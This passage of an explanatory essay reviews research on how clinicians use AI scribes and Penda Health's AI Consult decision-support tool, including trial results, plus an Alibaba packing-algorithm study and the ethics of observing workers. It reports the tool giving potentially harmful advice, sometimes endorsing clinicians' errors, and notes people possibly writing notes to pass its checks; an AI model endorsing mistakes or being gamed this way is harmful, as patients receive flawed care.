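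Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians at Irvine who review notes drafted by an AI scribe. They showed the clinicians examples of real edits and asked about the reasons for them. Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record, and 26 mentioned making notes more professional or easier to review. Nearly all had used the scribe in more than 50 visits, so the sample largely excluded people who had tried it and given up.

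Logs can show how much people change an AI tool's output. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that doctors left 14.9 per cent of 960 AI-drafted notes untouched and changed a median of 9 per cent of the words. One doctor changed less than 2 per cent on average, while another changed nearly 70 per cent.

Biro and colleagues planted the errors in a 2025 simulation. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 participants did not adequately address the errors.

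| Method | Result | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 17 of 30 clinicians described edits for accuracy | What they remember and will admit | How often they check |
| Log | Doctors edited 85% of 960 notes | Whether the text changed | Whether they read the rest |
| Planted error | 13 to 15 of 20 doctors did not deal with the errors adequately | Whether they correct a known error | What they do on a normal day |

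The studies covered different doctors and tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but all three kinds of result could be true of one doctor. Suppose she signs 100 drafts, 20 of which contain a serious error. She reads 95 of the 100, changes something in 85, mostly the wording, and corrects six of the 20 errors. In an interview, she can truthfully say that she reads almost every draft and has caught some bad mistakes. The log shows edits to 85 per cent of her notes. In a planted-error test that reflected her normal practice, she would correct 30 per cent of the errors.

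Logs can also understate how much doctors check, because a doctor may read a draft carefully, find it correct and change nothing. Not all edits involve checking, either. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added a median of 50 words to each note and deleted none, so many of them may have been completing the notes rather than correcting them. Doctors in a simulation may take less care because no patient is at risk, or more care because they know researchers will look at their answers.

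### Protecting the people under observation

People may behave differently when somebody is watching, which researchers often call the Hawthorne effect. A nurse, for example, might follow the procedure more closely than usual. Zaheri and colleagues worried instead that participants might attempt more workarounds than usual, so they did not mention workarounds in the invitation or instructions. This makes behaviour more natural, but people can't give fully informed consent if they don't know what a study is about. A long stay like the one in Wales gives staff time to get used to the observer, so the purpose of the study doesn't have to be hidden.

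Workers also hide practices that could get them into trouble, as the Australian nurses did when they denied workarounds that researchers had seen. Alcaras and Ricci report that people play down their use of chatbots because colleagues may consider it lazy, unethical or incompetent, so they met participants away from their workplaces. They also let participants annotate and challenge drafts of the findings, which can correct an outsider's mistakes but also lets participants tone down anything awkward. Guo and colleagues asked two interviewees to review their interpretations, but the initials suggest that both were also authors of the paper, which would make the review much less independent.

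The most serious risk is that managers use the findings against the people studied. A study of early taps on "assessed" could lead managers to discipline staff, and a log kept to improve a tool can also be used to rank the people who use it. Researchers usually remove names and restrict access to the data. At Irvine, only the study's authors could see the interview data.

Removing names may not be enough to protect people's identities in a small workplace. Wilson and colleagues mention that the same very experienced allocator worked both of the shifts they compared, so a colleague with an old rota could probably work out who it was. Lee and colleagues changed or removed names and roles, but their own names and university appear on the paper, so people there may still recognise the managers it criticises.

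Researchers can agree with an employer that managers will receive only grouped results and will not use them for discipline. Researchers also need to decide what they will do if they see a patient in immediate danger, and to explain this to staff before asking for their consent, because a promise of confidentiality can't reasonably cover that situation. Usage logs are the hardest data to protect with such agreements, since the employer often already holds them and may be able to analyse them without a researcher.

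## What happens when a tool is redesigned around actual use?

An organisation that has watched people use a tool can change the tool to suit them. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, did this with an AI assistant called AI Consult, and researchers studied the tool before and after the redesign. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently after three years of academic training and a year's internship, but are not doctors.

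### Version 1: press a button for advice

Penda introduced AI Consult in February 2024. Clinicians who wanted advice pressed a button in the patient's electronic record, chose a type of advice, and received a written answer from a language model. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4 to 47 per cent of visits in eight months. After hearing that the answers were too long for a busy clinic, Penda had added a one-paragraph option, which accounted for 61 per cent of requests.

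Some clinicians consulted the tool only about complex or unclear cases and skipped it when a case looked familiar. Obong’o and colleagues concluded that if a tool gives advice only on request, overconfident clinicians won't ask for it when they should. The researchers did not measure patients' outcomes, so they couldn't show how often the clinicians' confidence was misplaced.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from mid-2024 in which a clinician had requested the longest form of advice. The advice led to no change in the record in 62 per cent of these visits. In 362 visits, the clinician continued with a potentially harmful plan even though the tool had given helpful guidance.

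The physicians also judged 7.8 per cent of the tool's answers potentially harmful. Some mistakes came from a lack of information about how Penda's clinicians work. For example, they write "FGC" for "fair general condition", which the model once expanded to "female genital circumcision". Penda's earlier audit of 100 answers had found none harmful. If the true rate was 7.8 per cent, finding none in 100 would be very unlikely, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards.

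The researchers counted clinicians as following 22 per cent of the beneficial advice and 58 per cent of the harmful advice. The comparison may be unfair. In the most serious cases, which the researchers re-examined, the tool had mostly endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians could "follow" such advice by doing nothing, while following beneficial advice usually meant changing the plan.

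### Version 2: advice without asking

In January 2025, Penda released a version that checks every visit in the background. When a clinician fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis, and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to the model, without the patient's name. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means moderate concerns, which the clinician can choose to read. A red pop-up means a possible danger, and the clinician must acknowledge it but can leave the plan unchanged.

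*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds the example about children's blood pressure.

| What Penda found | What it changed |
|---|---|
| Advice came too late if the tool waited until the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, because the clinician had already explained the plan and found it awkward to retract | The tool checks the notes when the clinician leaves a field |
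| Acknowledging an earlier red alert while typing set off a check of the half-written notes, which produced more red alerts | Acknowledging an alert no longer sets off a check |
| Clinicians who saw no alert waited in case one was coming | A green tick appears when there are no concerns |
| Red alerts asked for more of the patient's history than clinicians could realistically record | The threshold for history is more lenient, but missing vital signs still turn the alert red |
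| Alerts asked for children's blood pressure, which Penda doesn't routinely take | The tool stopped asking |
| Answers slowed down when many clinicians were working at once | New code brought the average wait to under three seconds |

Penda found several of these problems in testing, but discovered the slow answers only when staff shadowed clinicians at every clinic. Penda used GPT-4o, now long out of date, partly because a slower model that reasoned better might have answered after the clinician had moved on.

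In one case, Penda changed the work to fit the tool. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, when a warning about the prescription was of little use. Penda coached them to write during the visit and wait for the tool's response before taking the next step, which was a major change for some of them.

### Fewer errors, once staff had support

From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. For the others, the software recorded the alerts it would have shown but kept them hidden. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits.

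In the main period, from March, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The paper also reports that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one treatment error for about every 14. Together, these figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35 to 29 per cent of visits, and treatment errors from 57 to 49 per cent. Even with the tool, about half of the patients received treatment that the raters judged to be flawed.

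The redesign alone seems to have achieved little at first. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the tool's last check of some part of the visit still showed red. In the first weeks this share was 35 to 40 per cent both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for those who couldn't. OpenAI reports that clinicians often ignored red alerts because they did not know how important the alerts were.

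Penda then began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others, and managers praised those who used it well. Clinicians also received their own left-in-red rates and a comparison with their peers'. The rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4 per cent in the first month, which could have been chance, to the 13 per cent in the main period. But Penda was also making the software faster and more reliable, so the study can't separate the effects of the coaching and the software improvements.

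Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer alerts over time. The share of visits in which the tool's first check of at least one part of the notes was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent, while the other group's share stayed at 45 to 50 per cent. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. They may also have been learning to write notes that passed the tool's checks. By the end, their notes were about a fifth longer than the other group's, and the physicians rated the visits from the records alone. Ratings by language models of the same kind of records showed a larger benefit than the physicians' ratings did. The researchers suggest that this might be an example of Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

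Both explanations are probably partly true. A fuller record is useful in itself, but it takes time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Eight days later, 3.8 per cent of the patients Penda could reach in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two patients died, one in each group, and the tool had produced red alerts about both. One was a baby with low oxygen whose clinician had access to AI Consult. Alerts did not appear reliably in those early weeks, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several authors work for Penda.

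### Did patients get better?

A randomised trial designed to measure patients' outcomes began four days after that study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which included 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

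Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate slightly favoured the tool, with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a small one. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2 per cent to 1, which was ambitious because nearly all patients at these clinics recover anyway. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths could take more than 100,000 patients.

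Clinicians' recorded decisions did improve. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and found that clinicians with the tool had 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and about the same advantage for treatment plans. Some of this improvement may again come from better writing, since the software let clinicians copy its suggestions into the record. Clinicians with the tool prescribed antibiotics to patients with fever about as often as those without it.

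Version 1 had been available at every clinic in 2024, and some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used version 2 only days earlier. If they had learned from AI Consult, the trial would understate the difference between having the tool and never having had it. Both studies compared version 2 with no tool, so neither shows how much better it is than version 1.

In the trial, Penda added no incentives to use the tool. The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92 per cent of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. Requiring clinicians to acknowledge a pop-up warning doesn't ensure that they act on it.

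### Predicting which box a worker will choose

Penda changed its tool after watching and listening to people. The Chinese online retailer Alibaba had earlier tried a more automatic approach, using an algorithm to predict when workers would depart from its instructions. Software at Alibaba's warehouses specified which items workers should pack, in what order and in which box, to waste as little space as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, which slowed packing. They usually switched to a larger box.

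Sun and colleagues distinguish two causes of deviation. In an information deviation, the worker has a better solution because they have information the algorithm lacks, perhaps that an item doesn't fold. In a complexity deviation, the worker can't or won't carry out the instruction exactly, for example because the items fit only in one awkward arrangement.

The researchers used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They tested this in a two-week randomised experiment in 2018, which covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to a summary of the paper by Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022). Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent.

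The new algorithm saves time but uses more cardboard. Workers in the comparison group did not switch to a larger box for about 70 per cent of the targeted packages, so the new algorithm probably gave some orders more space than they needed. WashU Olin Business School's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020) reports that the time saved is worth more than the extra material. That is a reasonable trade for parcels, where the worst result is usually a box that is too big. However, workers rejected nearly a quarter of the revised instructions for these packages, so the algorithm predicted only some of their decisions.

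### What redesign cannot do

A redesigned tool is based on a new version of work-as-imagined. AI Consult now depends on clinicians writing notes while the patient is in the room and understanding what the colours mean. The green tick was a sensible way to deal with clinicians' waiting, but it could mislead them. Raters found a treatment error in 34 per cent of visits in which the tool's final rating of the treatment was green. They often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the exact figure is doubtful, but a clinician who treats the tick as an all-clear is relying on it too much. Penda will have to keep watching how clinicians use the tool, because they will develop new habits around the new design.

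Redesign can also build in bad habits. The alerts about incomplete histories were medically reasonable, and Penda relaxed them because clinicians would have had to change their note-taking too drastically. This was probably right, since clinicians who saw too many red alerts would have learned to ignore them all, and history-taking errors still fell by 32 per cent. But the tool now accepts less complete histories than its designers first wanted. If Penda relaxes the threshold again whenever clinicians fall short, the standard could slip as NASA's did.

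The warehouse method carries more of this risk because it learns what workers do without learning whether they should do it. Applied to Shucle's ride-pooling software, the method could build drivers' speeding into the timetable without anyone's approval.

A more insistent design may also remove discretion that people need. One Penda clinician complained that the tool showed red when they prescribed injections, even after they had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. An injection makes sense for somebody who can't keep a tablet down. If the clinician keeps the prescription, the visit may count as left in red and lower their ranking among colleagues. Penda could avoid penalising good judgement by reviewing a sample of these visits, but a clinician worried about the ranking may still change the prescription.

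Of the trial's 1,000 red alerts, experts judged 918 to be good advice and 42 to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. If clinicians ignored 23 per cent of each kind, making them follow every alert would put into practice about 213 more pieces of good advice and about ten more pieces of bad advice. That seems worthwhile unless bad advice does much more harm than good advice prevents, or clinicians already tend to ignore the bad advice. A company can also remove the person's decision altogether, as Anthropic did by default when it replaced manual approval prompts in Claude Code with an automated reviewer.

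### Change the software, the staffing or the rule?

Redesign suits problems that the tool itself causes. Training could not have made Penda's loop of repeated alerts useful, and once engineers had fixed it, every clinician benefited at little further cost. Redesign is less suited to work that depends on judging another person's reactions. Duke could have sent its sepsis scores straight to the emergency doctors, but staff had cancelled most of its earlier pop-ups. The nurses' time costs more each year than a software change, but a nurse can adjust to a doctor's mood or an unusual case without waiting for a software update.

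Sometimes the rule is the problem. If drivers can meet a timetable only by speeding, a better screen won't help them, but allowing more time for each detour would. Changing a rule can be inexpensive, but managers have to give something up, in this case a promise to passengers about arrival times.

Penda rewrote the software, assigned experienced staff to coach, and expected clinicians to write their notes during the visit. No study has tested these three approaches separately, so a clinic that copied only the software might get results closer to those from Penda's first month.

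On the invented ward, the hospital could add a button marked "seen recently, will check again" so that the nurse no longer has to tap "assessed" to quiet her phone. The record would then be accurate, and the next shift would know that nobody had examined the patient since the alert. But the ward would still need another member of staff to sit with the confused patient, and five minutes would still be an unrealistic limit for a nurse with nine patients. If the hospital changes nothing else, she may press the new button for all of them.
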